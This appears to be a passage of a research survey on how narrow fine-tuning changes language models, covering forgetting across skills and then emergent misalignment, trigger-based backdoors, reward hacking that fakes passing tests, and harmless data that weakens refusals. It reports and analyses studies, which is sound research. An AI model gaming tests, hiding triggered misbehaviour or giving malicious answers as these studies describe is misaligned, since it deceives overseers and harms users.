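| Arithmetic (50 questions) | 32 | 2 | 14 | 44 |
| Total | 70 | 15 | 15 | 70 |

The average is 70 percent both times, even though the model has lost a third of its correct answers on law. Separate averages for the two subjects would have shown this loss, but they would not show that a model had forgotten the rule about written notice if it had also learned one about deposits.

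Some of the 15 lost answers may only have been lucky guesses. Harmon's team assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, three guesses in four fail, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones, and the model really knew 60 answers, not 70. For an average score a, the lucky share is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying it by the share of wrong answers after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance:

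(1 − a before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a after) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

Subtracting 3 from 15 leaves 12 forgotten answers out of the 60 that the model knew.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that the questions a model first got right by luck are no harder for it than the others on the retest. But a model that still can't answer a question will guess again and miss three times in four, so 10 lucky guesses would produce 7 or 8 apparent losses. For strong models, which guess less, the remaining error seems minor. Harmon and colleagues suspect that final training barely changed Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model in their study, and it shows 1.3 percent forgetting and 1.4 percent backward transfer.

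### Coding, mathematics and reasoning models

Harmon's team applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests that cover nearly 100 subjects. The table gives some of the results as percentages of questions, corrected for guessing. Most of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen family or derived from it.

| Model after training | Content of the training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
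|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | General instructions | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Mathematical text | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | More mathematics, on top of Qwen2.5-Math | 50.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Long reasoning | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning about code | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
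| OpenMath2 8B | Mathematical solutions | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The coding model lost about one in eight of the answers it had known, but it gained nearly as many new ones, so a conventional comparison of average scores shows little forgetting.

General instruction tuning, which is not narrow, made the 7-billion-parameter model forget slightly more than the coding training did, though it also brought larger gains. Some forgetting therefore seems to accompany any substantial further training. Harmon and colleagues see a similar contrast among models trained on large amounts of reasoning data. The OpenThinker models, which were trained on a mixture of domains, mostly forgot less and gained more than models trained only on code.

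Reasoning training usually did little damage to academic subjects. QwQ-32B forgot 1.5 percent in mathematics, 2.2 percent in science and 3.1 percent in a group that includes law, history and philosophy. Its losses were much larger in the groups labeled "knowledge" (13.2 percent) and "culture" (15.7 percent), but these labels are broader than the tests they cover. The culture group consists of one test about sports and one about recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. General instruction tuning of the same base model caused losses of about 15 percent in both groups, so the reasoning training was not especially harmful there.

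The Qwen2.5-Math models are the clearest exception. Pretraining on mathematical text alone erased 20 of 74 percentage points in the subject group that includes law and philosophy, and restored fewer than 2. The instruction-tuned version then lost over two-fifths of what remained across all subjects. However, when Harmon's team read its answers, they found that it often ignored instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. These models were also limited to about 4,000 tokens per answer, while the others could use up to 32,000.

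Other specialized models also had trouble with answer format. The Nemotron models often put their answers inside Python code. Some models trained on code or mathematics kept answering with a number when the test required a letter. A coding model asked a plain question about an American president would answer it and then continue with a block of code. When the prompt included a few worked examples of the expected format, the coding models seemed to have forgotten much less. The tests therefore count some changes in behavior as forgetting. They can also miss others, since a model may keep all its knowledge and still become less likely to refuse a harmful request.

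Harmon and colleagues also tried a repair that takes little compute, averaging the parameters of a specialized model with those of its earlier version. This helped one model slightly but made another repeat words and typically fail to reach an answer.

### How far mathematical training carries

Mathematics is a popular subject for further training because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models to find out whether the gains reach other tasks. They used three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, coding and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions or spotting invented facts). Their transferability index compares the change in one of the other groups with the change in mathematics:

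TI = 100 × (average relative change in the other group) / (average relative change in mathematics)

The relative change on a test is (score after − score before) / score before. If mathematics improved, an index of 50 means the other scores rose half as much in relative terms, and a negative index means they fell.

In a controlled experiment, Huan's team trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. These are some of their scores:

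| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

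Imitation training raised mathematics scores by an average of 157 percent and lowered scores on tasks with little reasoning by 65 percent, so its index is −41. The index for reinforcement learning is +29. The subject matter was equally narrow in both cases, so the losses must depend at least partly on how the model learned.

The index is an unreliable measure. Another copy, which imitated solutions without a long thinking phase, has an index of +741.5 for other reasoning, although its scores on coding and medical exam questions fell. The index is so high because the copy's mathematics gain was small, which makes the ratio large, and because its score on one planning test rose from 10.7 to 69.3. The +29 for reinforcement learning also depends mostly on one test, where the model's score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, the index would be about 5. The experiment is good evidence that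 reinforcement learning on mathematics did no general damage to this model, but only weak evidence that it improved the model's general competence.

Imitation probably did some of its damage by changing the model's behavior. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, and guessing would score far above 2.3 percent, so the imitating copy must often have failed to give a usable answer. Huan's team also asked for a resignation email and counted the tokens each trained copy chose that the original model would not have ranked first. There were 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as the imitating copy approached the email like a difficult equation.

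Every publicly available model trained by imitation had a negative index for tasks that involve little reasoning, from −3 to −166. All but one of those trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most of the imitation-trained models started from versions that already followed instructions well, while the reinforcement-trained models started from raw pretrained versions, which had less of that skill to lose.

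The worst result was for s1.1-7B, which Harmon and colleagues also tested. They found it had forgotten 7.7 percent and gained 9.1 percent, a small net improvement. Both findings may be right, because Harmon's team used multiple-choice questions with detailed instructions on answer format, while Huan and colleagues included tests of conversation and instruction following. A model can keep most of its knowledge and still become worse at handling ordinary requests. The index also exaggerates any loss when the gain in mathematics is small.

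The kind of worked solution a model trains on also affects its general competence. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short mathematics solutions mixed with an equal number of general conversations, and compared it with a copy trained on the conversations alone. The mathematics training raised the score on school problems from 40.7 to 72.4 but lowered six of eight general reasoning scores by 1.4 to 2.9 points. The conversations probably prevented larger losses, since Zhou's team reports that models which finish their training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can stop understanding other instructions.

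By contrast, a 32-billion-parameter model called LIMO improved on general reasoning after training on only 817 mathematics problems with long solutions that included checks of their steps. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the long solutions, because the model also began to reason at greater length about other subjects. But LIMO is over four times as large as the model trained on short solutions, and it was trained on far less new material, so the length of the solutions may not be the only reason.

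### The order of training

A model often goes through several rounds of specialized training, and a later round can damage what an earlier one taught. Yang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *When Domains Interact* (2026) by using reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, science, logic and puzzles.

Training on any single domain raised scores in the other three, but much of the improvement may have come from learning to give answers that the scoring program could read. Before training, the model scored about 10 percent on a four-option science test, where guessing would earn 25 percent.

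Training on two domains in succession had less uniform effects:

| Training | Mathematics score | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

The mathematics score rose slightly when science training came second, but the science score fell to roughly the level of guessing when mathematics came second. If later training simply overwrote earlier training, the damage should have been about equal in both orders. Starting with science also left the model worse at mathematics than if it had never studied science. The model failed to gain mathematical skill rather than forgetting it, since it had not yet had its mathematics training.

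Logic and science interfered with each other differently. The logic score was 88.1 after logic training alone, 83.0 when science training followed, and 80.5 when science training came first. When Yang's team mixed mathematics, science, and logic in a single round, logic rose to 95.4 and science to 40.0, but mathematics fell to 80.4. Mixing therefore avoided the worst losses but did not produce the best score in every subject.

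Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains part of the pattern, because the model had probably been trained on much more mathematics than logic. They ran all of these experiments on one small model, so different pairs may clash in other models. But the results show that the harm from a round of narrow training can depend on what the model learned just before it. A developer who compares a specialized model only with its original general version could miss this.

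### A biomedical model that relies less on its images

The largest losses from medical training appear in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *The Illusion of Expertise* (November 2026), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues used MMStar, a general set of questions about images, to test versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that other developers had fine-tuned for biomedicine, food and remote sensing (the analysis of satellite and aerial images). The original model scored 0.550, the remote sensing version 0.542, the food version 0.525 and the biomedical version 0.347.

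To look for a cause, Zeng's team compared the models' hidden states. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and the hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer passes on to the next. For the same input x, the difference between the two versions has two parts:

hidden state after training − hidden state before = μ + ν(x)

Here μ is the same for every input, and ν(x) varies with the input and averages zero. The difference did not shrink when the image contained nothing to interpret. Averaged over the three domains, its size relative to the hidden state was 0.265 with the correct image, 0.285 with a blank one and 0.282 with random noise. It should have shrunk if the training had mainly taught the model to interpret medical images. Most of the change was therefore a constant shift, which pushed the model towards the language of its field whatever the image contained.

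Zeng's team suggests that training may produce this because biomedical answers use a fairly small vocabulary, so making those words more likely in general reduces the error on every example at once. Learning to connect each word to the right visual details takes longer, and there is less pressure to do it once the errors are small. They offer this as motivation for the experiments, not as a proven explanation.

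The biomedical version also relied less on images when it answered general questions. Zeng's team replaced the correct image with a misleading one and measured how much less probable the correct answer became, with a smaller drop indicating less reliance on the image. The probability of each token fell to about 35 percent of its earlier value in the original model, but only to about 48 percent in the biomedical version. The pattern was less consistent on questions from a specialized model's own field, where the remote sensing version was sometimes more sensitive to images than the original.

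The most important experiment tested whether the shift causes the lower score. Zeng's team estimated the shift from inputs with random noise, multiplied it by a factor α, and subtracted it at eight layers while the model was answering. With α = 0.6, the biomedical version's score rose from 0.347 to 0.457, recovering 54 percent of the original loss of 0.203. With α = 1.2, the score fell to 0.030. The same method recovered between 58 and 77 percent of the loss on three other image tests.

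Subtracting the shift of the other two domains only made the model worse, which suggests that the biomedical direction matters. Random directions had no effect on average at α = 0.6, but at α = 1.2 one of the three raised the score to 0.467, slightly above the best result for the real shift. The average across the three was 0.386 with a very wide spread, so Zeng and colleagues reasonably treat the high score as a fluke. However, they tested only three random directions, and they chose the best value of α on the same test they used to report the recovery.

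They repeated the experiment with biomedical versions of two other models:

| Model | MMStar before | After biomedical training | Best score with the shift subtracted | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 0.550 | 0.347 | 0.457 | 54% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 8 billion | 0.535 | 0.387 | 0.455 | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 0.327 | 0.072 | 0.077 | 2% |

The method failed on the Llama model. Zeng's team points to the model's design, which brings in visual information through separate connections, while the other two models process images and words in one sequence. The Llama model also scored 0.072 on multiple-choice questions, well below chance, so it may mostly have stopped giving usable answers. Subtracting a bias towards medical language would not fix that problem.

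LLaVA showed no measurable drop in its sensitivity to images, yet subtracting the shift recovered almost half of the performance it had lost. The shift may therefore harm general performance in some way other than by making the model neglect images.

A large shift does not always come with a large loss. The shift peaked higher in the food version (0.586) than in the biomedical one (0.452), but the food version lost only 0.025 on MMStar. Zeng's team also ran a short biomedical fine-tune with 20,000 examples, and that model scored 0.555, the same as the original in that comparison, so narrow biomedical data alone was not enough to cause the collapse. The length of training may matter, because in a much longer run the model's predictions kept improving on biomedical questions while getting worse on general ones.

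In the short fine-tune, Zeng's team added a training penalty for moving the average hidden state away from the original model's. The penalty reduced the shift by a factor of more than 30 and improved predictions on general questions. However, replacing half of the biomedical data with general data improved those predictions slightly more while barely changing the shift. The short fine-tune had not lowered the MMStar score even without the penalty, so these runs also cannot show that the penalty would prevent the collapse.

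Even in the Qwen model, 46 percent of the loss on MMStar remains unexplained. Zeng and colleagues mention erased knowledge as one possible cause. The knowledge behind the performance they recovered was clearly not erased, because the model could use it again without new training.

### Models trained to grade, and the effect of size

Grading is closer to judgment than most of these tests, because a grader has to weigh several qualities of an answer at once. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (May 2026), Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri fine-tuned models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to score texts from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. On a test built the same way as the training data, the smaller models improved greatly. For English, the average correlation between their scores and the reference scores rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

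The second test used texts that people had scored by a different method. On these texts, fine-tuning could make the larger models worse. It still helped the smaller models, but they graded less well than the large models without fine-tuning. The task was the same in both tests, so a model can apparently be outside its domain even when its task hasn't changed. Perhaps the larger models already graded well and fine-tuning limited them to one style of scoring, while the smaller ones still had to learn the basics.

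Studies usually find that larger models forget less, but the tests by Harmon and colleagues only partly support this. In the s1.1 family, forgetting fell from 7.7 percent at 7 billion parameters to 5.3 percent at 14 billion and 3.9 percent at 32 billion. In the coding models, it rose from 6.8 percent at 3 billion to 8.0 percent at 14 billion, then fell to 6.4 percent at 32 billion. Larger models know more to begin with, so the same percentage is a smaller share of their knowledge.

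The studies of mathematics, coding and reasoning cover models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests on image questions cover models with 3 to 11 billion. Only the graders and the medical model that Theimer-Lienhard's team built reach 70 billion. None of these studies fine-tuned the most capable models of late 2026, which may have more room to store a new field without disturbing the old ones but also have more general competence to lose.

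## When narrow training changes conduct on unrelated tasks

A model can keep its skills after narrow training and still behave differently on tasks outside that training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) discovered the best-known example by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with 0 percent before the training. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one advised an unhappy spouse to consider hiring a hitman. This behavior is called emergent misalignment, and it is an extreme case of the broad effects that Askell and colleagues warned narrow training could have.

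### The insecure-code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no comment. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer alter the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new tasks.

Betley's team then asked the model each of eight open-ended questions many times, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. The 20 percent figure applies only to these selected questions and does not estimate how often the model would give harmful answers in ordinary use. The team acknowledges that its tests may not predict practical harm.

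The most informative part of the experiment is the comparison with three other sets of models:

- The first learned from the same 6,000 requests, but with secure code as the answers.
- The second learned from the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.
- The third learned to comply with harmful requests, which people call jailbreaking.

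None of the comparison models showed similar misalignment. The secure-code models had equally narrow training, so narrow training on code can't explain the result. Insecure code alone can't explain it either, because the second set of models was also trained on it. Only the original data gave insecure code without warning to users who had asked for ordinary help.

The jailbroken models complied with harmful requests but did not give malicious answers to harmless questions. The insecure-code models typically kept refusing openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to harmless ones. Because these are separate changes in conduct, a test for one can easily miss the other.

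Betley's team also trained a version that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Such a model would probably pass ordinary testing.

### Other training that has the same effect

The training data does not have to involve code. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the evil instruction had little or no effect.

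Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 percent. Researchers at OpenAI found that at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure for emergent misalignment to appear. If a similar threshold applies to medical data, a few wrong answers in a large dataset would not be enough to cause it.

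In all these cases, researchers chose the bad data on purpose. A 2025 result from Anthropic is more worrying because nobody has to put bad answers in the training data for it to happen. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment after reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the type of training that companies use for their products. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole in the scoring. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs without doing the calculation. The model finds the cheat itself, and the scoring rewards it. Developers who are trying to make a model better at programming could therefore unintentionally change its conduct on unrelated tasks.

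Fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause the effect. One dataset consists of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Explanations based only on harmful content have difficulty accounting for this result.

### A persona, an intention or an easier lesson

One explanation is that the model learns to adopt a persona. Pretraining includes text by and about malicious people, so a model can already imitate them. Such a character might write insecure code, so training on that code makes the model more likely to imitate the character in other ways too. Betley and colleagues cite supporting work by OpenAI researchers, who used a sparse autoencoder to separate a model's internal activity into distinct features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that grew stronger during training on insecure code and then became active on unrelated questions.

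Altering a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence of what causes a behavior than finding a feature that merely accompanies it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar directions of internal activity in separately fine-tuned models. They could also suppress misaligned behavior in one model using a direction taken from another.

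Betley and colleagues emphasize the intention implied by the data. Their best evidence is the comparison in which users asked for insecure code, since the code was the same and only the apparent motive for writing it changed. This explanation fits well with the idea of a persona, because a motive is part of a character, but it accounts less well for the recorder solos, because bad taste doesn't clearly imply malice.

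A third explanation is that training may favor general solutions over narrow ones. A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning to do harm only when someone asks for code, or by learning to do harm in general. The general solution may be easier to learn because it needs no exception for other subjects. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), researchers have argued that it is also more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data with less error.

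In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) indirectly tested whether a model can learn risky financial advice without behaving worse on other subjects. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on such advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell, and looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference of this kind, and the gaps between runs shrank as they asked more questions. This suggests that training is unlikely to confine the effect to financial advice by accident, though changing the step size is a fairly mild way to search for such a result.

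These explanations are compatible. A broad lesson could be easier to learn because the model has already learned to imitate a malicious character in pretraining, and an apparent motive could determine which character training strengthens.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that describing emergent misalignment in terms of an evil persona makes it sound more general than it is. They think training a model on bad answers mostly affects how it answers other questions that it already represents as similar to the training questions.

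They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt and measured its distance from the average activity on the training questions:

distance = 1 − cos(activity on the prompt, average activity on the training questions)

The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so similar prompts have a distance near 0. Li's team then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more evil answers. For the original models, it was −0.07. The team reported results for the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged the scores over groups of prompts, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it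 is for single prompts, though the pattern appeared in many layers.

The format of the training data mattered as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Training on code produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average than training on the same content written as advice. An explanation based on similarity between training data and test questions predicts this, because most of the questions resemble requests for advice.

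They also found that the shared direction in earlier work is less general than it seemed. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3 percent. A developer who removed the same direction from every model could therefore make some of them worse.

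The case against a persona is weaker. Li's team compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. Distance predicted evil well in the fine-tuned models (−0.75), while the correlation in the instructed models averaged −0.08. But that average combines −0.66 for one model with +0.69 for another, so it doesn't show that distance and evil are consistently unrelated. An instruction to be evil also applies to the whole conversation, whereas fine-tuning could make an evil character more likely only when a question resembles the training data. The experiment counts against a complete change of personality, but not against a persona that some questions evoke more than others.

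The distance between the training requests and the test questions also can't explain why a model learns harmful behavior. In the original experiment, the secure-code and insecure-code models were trained on the same requests, so the test questions were equally distant for both, yet only the insecure code had the effect. The training requests seem to influence which other tasks are affected, and the answers seem to influence how the model's behavior on those tasks changes. Li and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so their findings may not apply to reward hacking.

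### Whether the effect is a mirage

Some researchers doubt how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, as earlier studies had found. The safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment after only 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

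The model's apparent resistance to a second round of risky advice came largely from a superficial feature of the data. Rao's team noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar and repeated the training, the second round could misalign the model again.

The quick and lasting cure largely disappeared, but emergent misalignment itself did not, despite what the title suggests. Rao and colleagues say that their findings do not imply that the effect is absent, although they think earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust it is. They also did not find the sudden internal shift that an earlier study had linked to the start of misalignment. Their main experiments use one model and one subject, so they are better evidence that answer length can mislead researchers than that it usually does.

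Small changes to the questions also affect the results. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight original questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The average evil score of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. A misalignment rate based on a single wording of eight questions is therefore a rough measurement.

### The EMERGE benchmark

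In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect more carefully. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight types of behavior: deception, discrimination, flattery, invented facts, abuse, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with weapons of mass destruction. They applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment.

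They excluded test items on the subject of the training. A model trained on insecure code may well write malware on request, but that would show only that it had learned its task. They also tested general ability separately, since a model that has become less competent can give bad advice even if its disposition hasn't changed.

For each behavior, they measured how much of the remaining room for misconduct the training used up:

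shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60 percent of cases before training and in 80 percent afterwards, the shift is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time after training. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviors | Shift in deception | Shift in dangerous content | Change in general ability (points) |
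|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Most of these models behaved clearly worse after training without losing much ability, so lost ability can't explain the effect in general. It may explain part of the result for Ministral, which had the largest shift and the largest loss of ability. The deception figures need some care because the models already deceived in 46 to 70 percent of the test cases before training, which left so little room for an increase that even a modest one produces a large shift.

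Betley and colleagues found the effect in about half of GPT-4.1's answers and almost none of those from weaker models, which suggested that greater capability makes it worse. EMERGE shows no clear relationship between the effect and model size, and its two newest models were the least affected. Gemma-4-31B still became more deceptive, however, and the near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to the training method barely altering the model rather than to robustness. Domingues's team trained small sets of added parameters instead of the whole model, and because of Qwen's unusual design, these left much of its machinery for combining information across the text unchanged.

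The original eight questions measured the overall size of the effect quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the EMERGE average, but they often failed to show which behaviors had changed. Training on the insecure-code dataset produced an average score of 0.00 on them across the eight models, even though it shifted discrimination by 0.18. The well-known 20 percent rate is therefore a result for GPT-4o and should not be taken as typical of models trained on insecure code.

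One limitation of EMERGE is that language models judged the answers. Another is that Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

### Equally narrow training with good answers

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control copy of the model on the same prompts, with good answers in place of bad ones. The controls' average shift was close to zero.

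The control result matters more for the question of specialization than the misalignment does. Suppose a general model is trained on dangerous answers to 6,000 questions about medicines and then advises a tenant to threaten the landlord. Without a control, someone could blame the training's narrow focus on medicine. The control is trained on sound answers to the same questions, with the same settings. If it still advises the tenant sensibly, the narrow focus can't be the cause. Betley's secure-code models support the same conclusion for programming. In both experiments, the models' conduct elsewhere depended on the quality of the training answers.

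Fine-tuning on good content can still worsen a model's conduct. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most upvoted answers for one version and the most downvoted for another. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted set caused more. A popular answer may be correct but curt or careless in a way a developer wouldn't want from an assistant. It may also differ so much from the model's usual style that learning it disturbs earlier safety training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

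Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used even more innocent material. Terry trained one model to name favorite teams from the American South and another to name favorite teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples each. Both models drifted from the original model's political answers in similar ways and with no clear leaning, although Terry had expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. For example, the original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both new models occasionally gave 1.

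When Terry asked for an explanation of a 1, one reply was that it should have been a 9. The models may have become less coherent, or the training may have taught them to express opinions where they had previously held back. Unlike EMERGE, this experiment had no control with equally brief answers that expressed no preference, so it can't show which feature of the data caused the change. It does show that harmless narrow data can change answers on an unrelated subject, even if it doesn't make them malicious.

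### Harmless training and weaker refusals

Other researchers have studied whether harmless fine-tuning makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Early studies found that it could. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on what the harmless examples teach the model to stop doing.

They fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, and refusals barely changed. They then used harmless requests that they had reworded so that the models were initially more inclined to refuse them. The answers remained harmless, and an automated check flagged none of the examples. This second set weakened refusals considerably. The table gives the average harmfulness of responses to a standard set of dangerous requests, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help:

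| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless instructions | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Reworded harmless instructions | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful instructions | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training the model to answer harmless requests it would have refused teaches it to refuse less in general, including when it ought to refuse. The 8-billion-parameter model refused ordinary instructions about as often as before, so the training had not disrupted all of its behavior.

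The researchers designed these data to produce the effect, which a typical company would not do. But some ordinary professional data may resemble them. For example, a cautious model might refuse to tell a nurse how much of an opioid is lethal, but a medical dataset would rightly train it to answer. None of these studies measured how often real medical data include such examples.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compares 14 medical models with their general counterparts. The models controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven models were safer after medical training and the other seven were not, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

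UltraMedical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models did so more often. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma was safer than its counterpart, but the 4-billion-parameter one was less safe. Medical training therefore has no fixed effect on safety, though the figures can't show which part of each developer's training caused the differences. The orders were all medical, so the test does not show how these models handle harmful requests on other subjects.

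In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medicine, law or finance and tested them on general harmful requests. Among models with earlier safety training, the share of harmful requests the models did not refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 after medical training. Truthfulness fell for Gemma-2 after medical or financial training, but rose slightly for a Llama model after legal or financial training.

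### False alarms in safety tests

Some reports of lost safety are measurement errors. In Paramkusham's first results, one model's safety appeared to have collapsed. The scoring program detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", and it missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. This inflated the model's failure rate several times over.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that models trained on multiple-choice science questions learned to answer with a single letter, and that some also did this when asked for dangerous information. An automated safety judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter could not help anyone do harm.

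The results also depended on when safety was measured. In most of the models, safety fell during the first passes through the training data and then improved. By the end, only the smallest of the four models was less safe on average than before, and one had become safer. A study that stopped after one pass could have reached a different conclusion.

Harmless fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less safe, and this is not always a side effect of damaging the model. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning raised one model's rate of unsafe answers, as measured by an automated judge, by 14.1 points, while random changes of the same size to the model's parameters had almost no effect. In a second experiment, the model got better at summarizing articles, the task it was training for, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. A developer who checked only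 the summaries would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### How both findings can hold

Emergent misalignment mainly concerns harmful answers to innocent questions, while a weaker refusal only matters when someone asks for something harmful. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the near-zero results for good answers and the evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals. Rao and colleagues, like Betley's team, found that the two kinds of conduct can occur separately. Their model gave misaligned answers to benign questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

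This can't be the whole explanation, because half of the behaviors in EMERGE involve prompts where refusing counts as the right response. If good narrow training usually destroyed refusals, the matched controls should have shown it. The controls' results are closer to what Wang and colleagues found with ordinary instructions, which also left refusals almost intact. On this evidence, harmless fine-tuning probably has little effect on refusals by default, but it can weaken them when the data repeatedly reward the model for answering prompts it used to refuse.

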